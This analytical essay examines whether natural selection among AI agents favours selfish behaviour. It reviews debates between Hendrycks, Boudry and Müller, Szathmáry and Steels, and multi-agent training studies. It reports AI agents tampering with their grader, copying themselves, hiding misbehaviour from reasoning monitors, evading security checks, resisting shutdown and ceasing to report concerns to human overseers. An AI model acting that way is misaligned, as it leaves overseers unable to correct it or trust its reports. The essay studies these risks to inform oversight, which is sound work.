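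3. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and occasionally something more profitable, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. Agents that break the law could become common this way even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks therefore thinks it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AIs. The paper says only that selection "may be" a dominant force, but in lecture slides Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment, or conflict with human aims, inevitable given natural selection.

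He uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases the spread of an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI has selfish intentions. His examples include a liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

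If "selfish" only means good at spreading, the second premise is almost true by definition, and the conclusion isn't alarming. An assistant that spreads because it gives good medical advice would count as selfish, though it doesn't spread at people's expense. If "selfish" means harmful to people, the argument also needs the claim that harmful traits help AIs spread. Hendrycks suggests several that might, including seeming more useful than one is and being hard to switch off.

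He also considers how altruism evolves in nature and finds little that would protect people. Animals often help partners that return the favour, but very capable AIs might need nothing from us. Groups of AIs would include people only if people made the groups more successful. Animals also help their relatives, but he expects this mechanism to make AIs favour one another.

His first premise counts a wide range of changes as evolution. He requires only that each version resemble the one before for there to be inheritance, so Google's continual updates to Chrome qualify. Those updates alone are not selection, for the same reason that retraining a single model is not. Selection between browsers began when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome. Microsoft later built Edge on the same technology as Chrome, so the successful design gained a descendant at a rival company.

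### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders have often chosen gentle dogs to breed. A biologist could call the genes for gentleness "selfish" because they promote their own copying, but the dogs that carry them are still gentle. Developers and customers likewise decide which AIs have successors, and they mostly want obedient and helpful ones.

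They also argue that foresight makes selection less Darwinian by Godfrey-Smith's scores for populations. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, redesign a system in one step, and borrow improvements from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Ruthless competition between companies is therefore different from blind selection among their products.

The domestication argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends on what breeders can measure. The farmer who breeds from his best layers ends up with bullying hens even though he completely controls their reproduction. The argument from foresight shows that natural selection may explain less about AI than Hendrycks supposes, but it doesn't show that the result will be safe, because engineers with a faulty test can move quickly in the wrong direction. Borrowing between companies may also only change what selection acts on,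 since a prompt that ten companies copy has a clear line of descent even if their models don't.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if superintelligent AIs "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Selection would then favour AIs that resist reprogramming and shutdown. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of reproduction, and whether that control is enough.

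### A market with twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how ordinary payment rules affect a population of agents. Each run began with 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units of currency for answering.

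In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third condition without payments, they replaced two agents at random each round and also chose at random which agents' prompts to use for the replacements.

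At first, the average agent did about equally badly in both markets. It answered 37% of problems correctly and used about 310 tokens, so it lost around 215 units a round in one market and 210 in the other, and would be bankrupt after five rounds in either. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
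|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The rise in accuracy under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may improve the prompts. If so, rewriting could account for about half of the 57-point improvement in the first market. It can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the second.

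The agents couldn't have schemed, because they didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. In the second market, payment didn't depend on accuracy, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so selection for short answers produced more wrong answers.

This is a problem for the domestication argument, because whoever set that payment rule controlled reproduction and still got agents that were nearly useless at arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for Hendrycks's argument. The wrong answers were a by-product of another trait that helped the agents spread, and the researchers chose two traits they already knew to be linked. Real customers would also soon stop paying for a service that was wrong nine times out of ten, though the danger is greater when they can't easily see what they are losing.

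### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

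Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think breeding itself may undermine control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers have selected plants and animals for traits that don't affect how well people can control the organisms' reproduction, but developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could help an AI deceive people or escape. An AI also doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects.

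The three researchers also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of 100,000 unauthorised agents have a trait that helps them hide. A security check removes 99% of the agents without the trait but only 90% of those with it, leaving 999 without it and 10 with it. If the survivors multiply and pass on their traits, agents with the trait make up about 1% of the population after one check, 9% after two and half after three. But if no survivor can copy itself, and the operator starts every new agent from a clean original, the same checks produce no evolution. The researchers therefore want humans to have complete central control of AI reproduction.

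Boudry replied in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Quillette also published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He points out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and the computers now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

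Chess computers show that a system can be capable without being ambitious, but they are poor evidence about agents that write software and use the internet, because some of the skills that make those agents useful would also help them evade control. The PNAS argument also applies even if no agent wants power, as long as some variants happen to evade checks and then leave more copies.

Many people now copy and modify AI models whose weights are public, and the three researchers say this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that it is still breeding, but with many breeders, as there were for medieval crops and dogs. If criminals select AIs for their ability to attack computers, he argues, the harm comes from the criminals' aims. He adds that AIs are less likely to all evolve towards the same selfish type when their breeders have different aims.

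Boudry is right that selection isn't blind when criminals breed agents, but the distinction may not matter to their victims. A single bad breeder could also release agents that reproduce without supervision. Boudry himself thinks some AIs will probably go feral at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

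### The exchange in July

Boudry repeated his case in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter published in PNAS in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's estimate of how close it is "overstated". They gave three main answers in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published with the letter.

They argue that breeding can go wrong because developers have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. A rough calculation supports this. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks on average, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no catastrophe. Ten million tasks after release would produce about 100.

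They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. The experiments are evidence against the idea that unsupervised reproduction is technically remote, but they don't show that any such copies have begun to differ, compete and pass on their differences.

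Their remaining answer is that governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think human society could collapse. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that this appeal to the precautionary principle weakens their case, although he is open to regulating unacceptable risks. They disagree less in practice than this suggests, because Boudry had already said in his earlier essay that self-replicating agents should probably be banned outright.

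In a second letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask how a regulator could tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model.

- Can it start new instances by itself?
- Do prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist and pass to later instances?
- Can it produce variants, for example by rewriting its prompt or merging models?
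- Do rewards, popularity, profits or survival favour some variants over others?
- Can it act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud computing account?

The letter also proposes limits, such as a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These are mostly yes-or-no rules. The letter calls for measurable thresholds but doesn't specify how much inheritance or selection would be too much. Its list of five properties is still useful, because an assessor could find all five in a system whose prompts and memories change, even if its model never does.

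### Who is being selfish?

Hendrycks expects AIs that are hard to deactivate to outlast those that are easy to deactivate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of one model, and one instance dodges shutdown for a day. That instance gains a day of running time. But if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company reacts by withdrawing the whole model a day early, the copies lose about ten days of running time on average:

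10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Resisting shutdown then helps the instance but harms its lineage of copies. Selection among instances could favour resistance only if the extra time let the instance pass something on, such as a saved note or a modified prompt. Selection among models would tend to remove it.

Hendrycks switches between these units. The unit seems to be a single agent when he discusses resistance to deactivation, but it is a design or product when he discusses companies copying one another's designs. His claim that many generations could pass in minutes fits agents that copy themselves or edit their own code, but not model versions that each need a long round of training and testing.

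His critics often have model versions in mind. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry's evidence of human control is that "GPT-4 isn't autonomously spawning GPT-5". This is true, but prompts and memories might still spread among the instances of GPT-5 within a week. A company can carefully select which models it develops without monitoring what its agents copy from one another.

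Two formal models from late 2026 calculate how fast a unit multiplies, so each needs a definition of that unit. In Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), individual AI instances reproduce, but they belong to lineages that share weights and infrastructure. Instances inherit a probability of helping people, so selection acts among lineages with different probabilities.

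Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, instead count active AI systems that could help add more systems. They count a controller and its subagents, the agents it delegates work to, as one unit when they act as one system. If a controller starts nine subagents and deletes them an hour later, someone counting instances would record nine births and nine deaths, but Crawley and Tanaka would record no change.

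| Source | Unit | What counts as a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Sometimes an agent, sometimes a design or product | A copy, an imitation or a new version |
| Human Progress | Model version | The developer's next model |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Agent with its own prompt | An agent with a rewritten version of that prompt |
| Lo and Zhao | Instance within a lineage that shares weights | Another instance in the lineage |
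| Crawley and Tanaka | Active system, including any subagents | Another active system |

Crawley and Tanaka's model describes population growth, not natural selection. They keep the mix of different systems fixed as the population grows, so no variant can displace another. The model is still relevant to selfishness because it shows what cooperation among agents could do. Misaligned agents try to gain access to computers and run more agents on them. Let p be the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and μ the share of agents lost in the meantime. The population grows when

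κ × p > μ

If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the agents need a success rate above 20% to grow in number. A small group that succeeds 10% of the time shrinks by 5% per attempt on average. If a larger group pools its discoveries and succeeds 30% of the time, it grows by 5% per attempt on average, even though no single agent has become more capable. The agents cooperate with one another and harm the owners of the computers.

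### Hamilton's rule for copies

The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. If helping costs the helper c, gives the recipient b, and r is their relatedness, selection favours help when

r × b > c

Hendrycks states this condition with the inequality reversed, but his conclusion that AIs would favour one another doesn't depend on the error.

Suppose an AI instance can give up 1 unit of computing time to provide another instance with 3 units, perhaps by sharing a result that would take the other longer to work out, and that instances with more computing time leave more copies. Selection then favours helping if relatedness is above one third. At a relatedness of 1, the benefit counts as 1 × 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 unit given up. At a relatedness of 0.2, it counts as only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so selection favours keeping the computing time.

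Relatedness here measures how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to have a helper as its partner. Suppose 10% of instances have a tendency to help, and each instance has one partner that may help it.

| | Relatedness 1 | Relatedness 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a helper's partner is a helper | 100% | 28% |
| Chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper | 0% | 8% |
| Average net gain of a helper | 2 | −0.16 |
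| Average net gain of a non-helper | 0 | 0.24 |

The first column could describe a company that builds each team from copies of a single agent. The second could describe an open market where agents from many companies work together and only sometimes meet copies of themselves.

Having the same weights doesn't determine r, because r also depends on where the tendency to help comes from. If training put the tendency into the weights, two copies of the model share it. If it comes from the system prompt, two instances with the same weights and unrelated prompts may be no more alike in this respect than two instances picked at random. If every instance in the population has the same weights, a tendency that comes from the weights doesn't vary among them, so selection among those instances can't explain it.

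Competition between copies can also cancel the benefit of helping them. If a company always runs 1,000 instances of a model and one instance helps another to multiply, the new copies only replace other copies. The lineage gains nothing unless the help also gives it a larger share of the company's computers.

Members of a selfish lineage can therefore be generous to one another. An instance might give up its compute, or accept deletion, if this helped its copies spread. Hendrycks allows for this by including nepotism in his definition of selfishness. But this generosity undermines his suggestion that evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict, at least within a lineage. Researchers who see copies cooperating also shouldn't infer that the copies will cooperate with people, who don't share their weights or prompts.

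### When would selection favour helping people?

With a relatedness of zero, selection works against an AI that gives up resources to help people unless the help brings something back. Lo and Zhao point out that people have to reward the specific lineages that helped them. If AI makes people richer and they spend more on every AI lineage, a lineage that contributed nothing gains as much as one that gave up resources to help. Lo and Zhao's condition for selection to favor helping resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness.

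They think such rewards matter most after a shared failure, because one fault in the weights or infrastructure can stop all of a lineage's instances at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a normal month each helpful instance leaves 1.5 successors and each self-directed one leaves 2. In one month out of ten, all the instances fail, and people restore 80% of the helpful ones and none of the others. A lineage with no helpful instances dies out at the first failure. In the long run, an all-helpful lineage grows by about 41% a month, while the best mixture, with 40% helpful instances, grows by about 51%. Selection would therefore favour lineages in which some instances help people, but most would still serve only themselves.

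The benefit disappears if people can't tell which instances helped them, or if AIs can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao show that people may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone shares its benefits. Even when selection favours some help, it may not be enough for people to survive alongside a growing AI population.

Their results on human control partly support both sides in the PNAS exchange. Penalties can make real compliance the best strategy, as Boudry expects of domestication. But if evaluation is imperfect and the penalties are too strong, evading control or only appearing to comply can do better. Once controls end, helpfulness gradually disappears unless people's rewards still favour it, so feral AIs might start out docile but not remain so.

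These results depend on the model's assumptions, especially that a lineage's tendency to help people is heritable and changes through reproductive success. A developer who can retrain a lineage that has become unhelpful doesn't have to wait for selection to remove it.

### Misconduct from training or from copying

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a test. Lo and Zhao report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Training can give every copy of a model the same tendency at once, so the number of agents isn't evidence that the behaviour evolved. Müller and colleagues accept this distinction between trained and evolved behaviour, but they argue that deception from either source gives AIs leverage over people, which might eventually help them to reproduce without control.

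Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models largely to their training on human writing. A model given the opening of a story about a rogue AI will continue it in character. To show that deception had evolved, he says, researchers would need evidence that deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and that heritable deceptiveness helped them do so. His explanation may not cover every case, since Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. But that is still an effect of training, not evolution by differential copying.

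Suppose two companies each have 1,000 AI agents, 100 of them deceptive. In the first company, each agent has one successor, and a new round of training makes one in six of the honest agents' successors deceptive, so the next generation has 250 deceptive agents out of 1,000. In the second, there is no retraining, but deceptive agents look more productive, so managers make three copies of each deceptive agent and only one of each honest agent. The next generation has 300 deceptive agents out of 1,200. The deceptive share rises from 10% to 25% in both companies, so no one could tell the companies apart by surveying their agents' behaviour.

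The remedies differ, though. The first company needs to change its training. The second could train perfectly honest agents and still see them replaced if managers kept copying whichever agents looked most productive. Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish the two causes.

| Evidence | If training caused the rise | If copying caused the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Successors of honest agents | Many are deceptive | Nearly all are honest |
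| Number of copies | Unrelated to deception | Deceptive agents leave more |
| Timing | Deception appears in many lineages after the same training | Deception increases as a few lineages expand |
| Copying agents at random | Deception still increases | The increase stops |

The last row describes the third condition in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, and their records of descent illustrate the row above it. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder. That wouldn't prove that a particular trait had helped the founder's descendants, since a harmless or harmful habit can spread because it is in the same prompt as a useful one. A researcher could test whether a habit helped by removing it from some copies, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and checking whether those copies had fewer successors.

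Training and selective copying can both act on the same system. For example, training might produce a deceptive habit, which then becomes common because users prefer to copy the agents that have it.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. These records would supply much of the missing evidence, but developers would also have to record how often each variant misbehaved and how many successors it left. Without those figures, developers with a complete family tree could trace where a deceptive agent came from, but they couldn't tell whether deception had helped its ancestors to spread.

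## Which practices limit selection within a team of AI agents?

Suppose an operator runs a team of ten agents on one model, and each agent keeps its own notes. Every evening the operator ranks the agents by how many tasks they finished, then replaces the notes of the bottom two with copies of the notes of the top two. This is selection within the team, because the notes meet all of Lewontin's conditions. If one of the top agents did well by following a note to take easy tasks and leave hard ones to teammates, that note will spread even if the team finishes less work.

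The operator could prevent this by making the agents alike, ignoring individual results when copying, or deleting the notes. Each would be a policing mechanism in Clarke's sense. She writes about living things, and the AI researchers cited below don't use her term, so applying it to their methods is an inference.

Policing in this sense is different from monitoring agents for misconduct. Selection can continue even if a monitor blocks every dangerous command, because the operator may still copy the notes of whichever agents finish the most tasks. An operator who deletes all notes every night limits selection without checking what any agent did.

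A team with little selection inside it can also behave badly as a whole. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a "CEO" agent with up to eight specialists, all receiving the same reward. They tested it in simulated scenarios at several stages of training. In one scenario, agents had a chance to take control from a human committee, and none did at any stage. But early in training at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, while later at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or the committee. In a second scenario, where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, reports to the human evaluators fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it,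 but they didn't test this.

### Making the members alike

All the agents in an Avalon team use the same weights, which Zarov and colleagues compare to a gene pool. The genome shared by the cells of one body might be a closer comparison, because a gene pool normally contains variation and a single set of weights contains none. The agents specialise only because they receive different instructions and information, much as cells with the same DNA become skin or muscle.

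Selection among members can't act on weights they all share, but members can differ in other ways. The Avalon CEO gives each specialist a role, a written description of it and a set of tools, and each specialist then builds up its own record of the work. An operator who copied the most successful specialist's whole set-up would pass all of these on. Starting every agent from the same prompt removes the differences in roles but somewhat weakens the division of labour, and the agents' notes will still begin to differ as soon as they do different work.

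Identical weights do not make agents cooperate either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. Sending information carried no penalty, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Teams of o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always shared. When the researchers automated the requests, so that the agents only had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. When they automated the answers instead, it reached 95%, so the agents could do the tasks but often failed to help one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, reached 79% without automation.

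Unlike the genes that an animal's cells share, a model's weights may not have spread by making their copies work together. Making a team's members alike stops selection from changing its mix of members, so it can preserve a bad habit as well as a good one. Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment to the sender for each truthful answer improved cooperation in the models that had been withholding information. Rewarding individuals can therefore help a team if the reward is for helping.

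### Individual and team rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. When a team shares one set of weights, each adjustment reaches every member, so no member leaves more copies of its weights than another. But if each agent receives its own reward, the behaviour of the successful agents becomes more common throughout the team. It is reasonable to call this selection among behaviours, though not among members.

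In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in teams of four small language models with shared weights. In one task, each agent knew one number and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four in order. With individual rewards, an agent earned something only if its own list was correct. An agent gained nothing by sending its number, which was useful only to its teammates. Agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually sent nothing. In the other task, the agents searched identical copies of a maze for an exit. A report of a dead end could help the agents that received it earn their own rewards, and the choice of reward made no significant difference.

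In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents dividing ten coins. In each round, each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 and 5 points, or 27.5 on average. If they give all the coins to the agent that earns more from them, the average is 50. The researchers trained some agents on their own points and others on the pair's total.

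| Task | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing private numbers, Jha and colleagues | 13% success | 93% success |
| Searching a maze, Jha and colleagues | 90.6% success | 89.6% success |
| Dividing coins, Piche and colleagues | 27.5 points per agent | 49.9 points per agent |

Individual reward does the most damage when an agent can't benefit from helping its teammates. The evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

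Team reward also leaves agents open to exploitation by outsiders. When Piche and colleagues paired an agent trained on the joint total with one trained on its own points, the team-rewarded agent averaged 17.5 points and the other 50.6. If an operator let such an outsider into a team and then copied members according to their individual scores, copies of the outsider would probably take over. A training method that taught agents to play greedily against greedy opponents narrowed the gap to 26.2 against 30.0, but two of the eight training runs on a simpler game ended in greedy play.

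Cooperation may depend on the situation, even in a team that has always shared its reward. During Avalon's training, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. But in a separate game, where agents could keep their money or put it into a common fund, average contributions rose to 81%, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed at 94% or more throughout training. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a matching team on individual rewards, so we can't tell from these figures what effect the team reward had.

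### Free riders and fair credit

Equal reward removes the advantage of taking credit from teammates, but it also removes the penalty for doing nothing. If nine agents solve a task while the tenth is idle, training reinforces the tenth agent's idleness as strongly as the others' work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) and a survey of training methods, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), both name free riding as a danger of shared rewards.

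Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found "lazy agents" in a two-agent system with shared weights and one final reward. One agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other was supposed to carry it out. As training went on, the second agent increasingly copied or summarised the plan, and sometimes wrote nothing. The pair's score on a standard test fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. One cause was that both agents received equal reward, and another was that the training formula gave more weight to solutions with fewer exchanges, which lazy agents tended to produce. Correcting the formula reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

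Developers can instead reward each agent for what it adds to the team. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) consider two agents that both answer a question correctly. A program submits the first agent's answer 80% of the time and the second's 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If only the chosen agent gets the point, the first agent earns 0.8 points on average, but its marginal contribution is zero because the team would have done just as well without it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the chosen agent trains it to maximise its own expected reward, including any reward it takes from its competitors.

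Giving every agent the team's full reward avoids this bias, but the signal gets noisier as the team grows, because each agent's reward also reflects its teammates' luck. In a test with nine-agent teams, agents trained on their estimated contributions improved more than agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, training on estimated contributions had no clear benefit. The program chose answers at random in the nine-agent test, so agents could not gain by competing to be chosen. The test therefore shows the benefit of a less noisy signal, not of ending that competition.

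If an operator used such estimates to decide which members to copy, selection would still occur within the team, but it would favour members that improved the team's results. Clarke's measure ignores the direction of selection, so by that measure a team could become less of an individual while its members became more useful to it.

### Copying the best-paid assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when people copy whichever AI assistants earn the most. For each game, they asked each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write 512 strategies with a collective attitude, under instructions such as "altruistic", and 512 with a selfish one, and then to turn each strategy into a short program.

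A population of 512 simulated users played these programs against one another in random groups of 4 or 64. The assistants were anonymous and couldn't communicate. The study used three kinds of game, each lasting 20 rounds.

- In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute.
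- In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock that can collapse if they take too much.

After at least four games each, every user compared results with a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well and rose to at most 73% if the peer had done far better. A user who copied then drew a new strategy of the same type, so users inherited a model and an attitude but not a particular program. Occasional random changes kept every type available. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 2,000 generations each, and averaged the last 100 generations. In the table, welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

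| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in the larger groups, and welfare was low. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some consisted entirely of collective users, whose high payoffs encouraged others to copy them. If half the population is collective, a collective user has a one-in-eight chance of being placed only with other collective users in a group of four, and practically no chance in a group of 64.

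In the public goods game, players also lost more by contributing in larger groups. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 in a group of four but only 2 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss per unit therefore nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97, so the effect of group size in this game may not come only from the mix of users in each group.

The study illustrates the risk of selecting team members by individual payoff, although its groups were not teams, because the assistants worked for different users and the groups broke up after each game. Suppose two players in a group of four contribute to the fund in one round. Each contributor ends with 1 unit and each free rider with 2, so an operator who copies the highest-scoring member will copy a free rider. If the operator instead credits all four with the group's average of 1.5, the free riders no longer score higher than their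 groupmates. Willis and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it would leave the free riders in a successful group as likely to be copied as the contributors.

Fixing every assistant's model and attitude would stop this kind of selection but wouldn't guarantee a good result. In the common resource game, groups of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies reached about 50% welfare. The numerical results varied with how strongly payoffs influenced copying, but larger groups remained riskier.

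Other research on competitive pressure has had mixed results. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one study in which competition for survival made debating agents too competitive and worse at their task, and another in which survival incentives and scarce resources led simulated agents to form more cooperative societies.

### Deleting memories

An operator who wipes the agents' memories between attempts can let them differ, and judge them individually, without causing selection to accumulate. Jha and colleagues started every attempt with new agent names, empty histories and an empty message board. A useful message could help the team during one attempt, but later agents inherited only the weights.

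Deleting agents' notes limits selection among them only if it happens faster than copying. If one of ten agents writes a persuasive note in the morning, and every agent that has the note passes it to one more agent each hour, all ten will have it within four hours. Deleting the notes at midnight ends that lineage, as death ends the evolution of a tumour, but by then the note has had a working day to displace other notes.

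The operator must also find all the copies. Avalon agents have a shared workspace, a message board and an archive, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work. Clearing an agent's private history would leave copies of the text in all these places. A habit could also enter the weights if the developer later trained on the logs.

Deletion also destroys useful lessons. An operator could keep some of them by maintaining one approved set of notes and giving it to every agent. The agents would then all inherit the same notes. This policing would limit selection among the agents but not among their notes, which would compete for a place in the approved set. A note that only sounded useful could still be approved.

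### Letting only a coordinator found teams

If only the coordinator can create new agents, it resembles a germ line, because the other members can't found lineages of their own. In Avalon, only the CEO can hire and dismiss specialists, and each new specialist starts from the CEO's description of its role. But training still uses every agent's work to adjust the shared weights. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the coordinating agent and kept its subagents' weights fixed. A subagent's conduct then can't change the weights of later subagents. The developers did this because assigning credit among the agents was hard and training them all was unstable, but the practice would also limit selection.

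A coordinator that creates every member of a team can still choose new members according to what earlier ones did. During Avalon's training, the share of new specialists hired as verifiers rose from 8% to 19%, and in software-building tasks the share hired as leads rose from about 1% to 11%. Some roles can therefore become much more common even when only one agent does the hiring. These increases aren't evidence that specialists were competing, because training also changed the CEO's choices. If the coordinator based new roles on the specialists whose reports looked best, a specialist that exaggerated its progress could leave more successors than an honest one. An operator could prevent this by fixing the roles in advance, but the coordinator then couldn't replace a role that wasn't working.

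## Which practices create or erase differences between teams of AI agents?

Teams of AI agents can undergo selection only if they show heritable variation in fitness. Even if an operator stops all selection inside each team, choosing between teams might change nothing, because the teams might be too alike.

### Where a team's differences lie

Suppose a company runs 20 teams that handle insurance claims. One makes unusually few mistakes, so the company creates five new teams from it. Whether the new teams also make few mistakes depends on what caused the first team's low error rate and what the company copies.

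| Where the difference lies | When a new team inherits it |
|---|---|
| Weights | It runs on the same fine-tuned model |
| Prompts | The operator reuses the text |
| Memory | The operator copies the notes, and the new team's model responds to them in the same way |
| Tools | It has the same programs and permissions |
| Membership | It has the same mix of models and roles |
| Division of labour | Prompts or notes describe the arrangement, or it reliably develops again |

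A division of labour is the easiest of these to lose. Two agents might have developed an unwritten habit of checking each other's sums, and a new team with the same prompts and tools might never develop it.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's memory heritable if it lasts long enough for an agent to reload it, affects behaviour, and can reach later agents or versions of the system. A log that no agent reads would not count as heritable.

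Copied notes can also affect different models differently. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, record 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions using its own records or the other's. When the records were facts in a fixed format, changing which model wrote them shifted accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. When they were notes in a model's own words, using the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.9 points for one model and lowered it by 13.3 points for the other. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%, which probably explains much of the difference. A new team may therefore inherit its predecessor's omissions even if it runs on a better model.

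Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. They pressed the models to break rules in 12 regulated fields. All three promised to follow the rules, but their decisions differed significantly between some pairs of models. The description and memories made one model much more likely to follow the rules and had little effect on the other two. Giving the description and memories to only one of two teams might therefore create a large difference in behavior if both run on one model, and almost none if both run on another.

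### Practices that create differences

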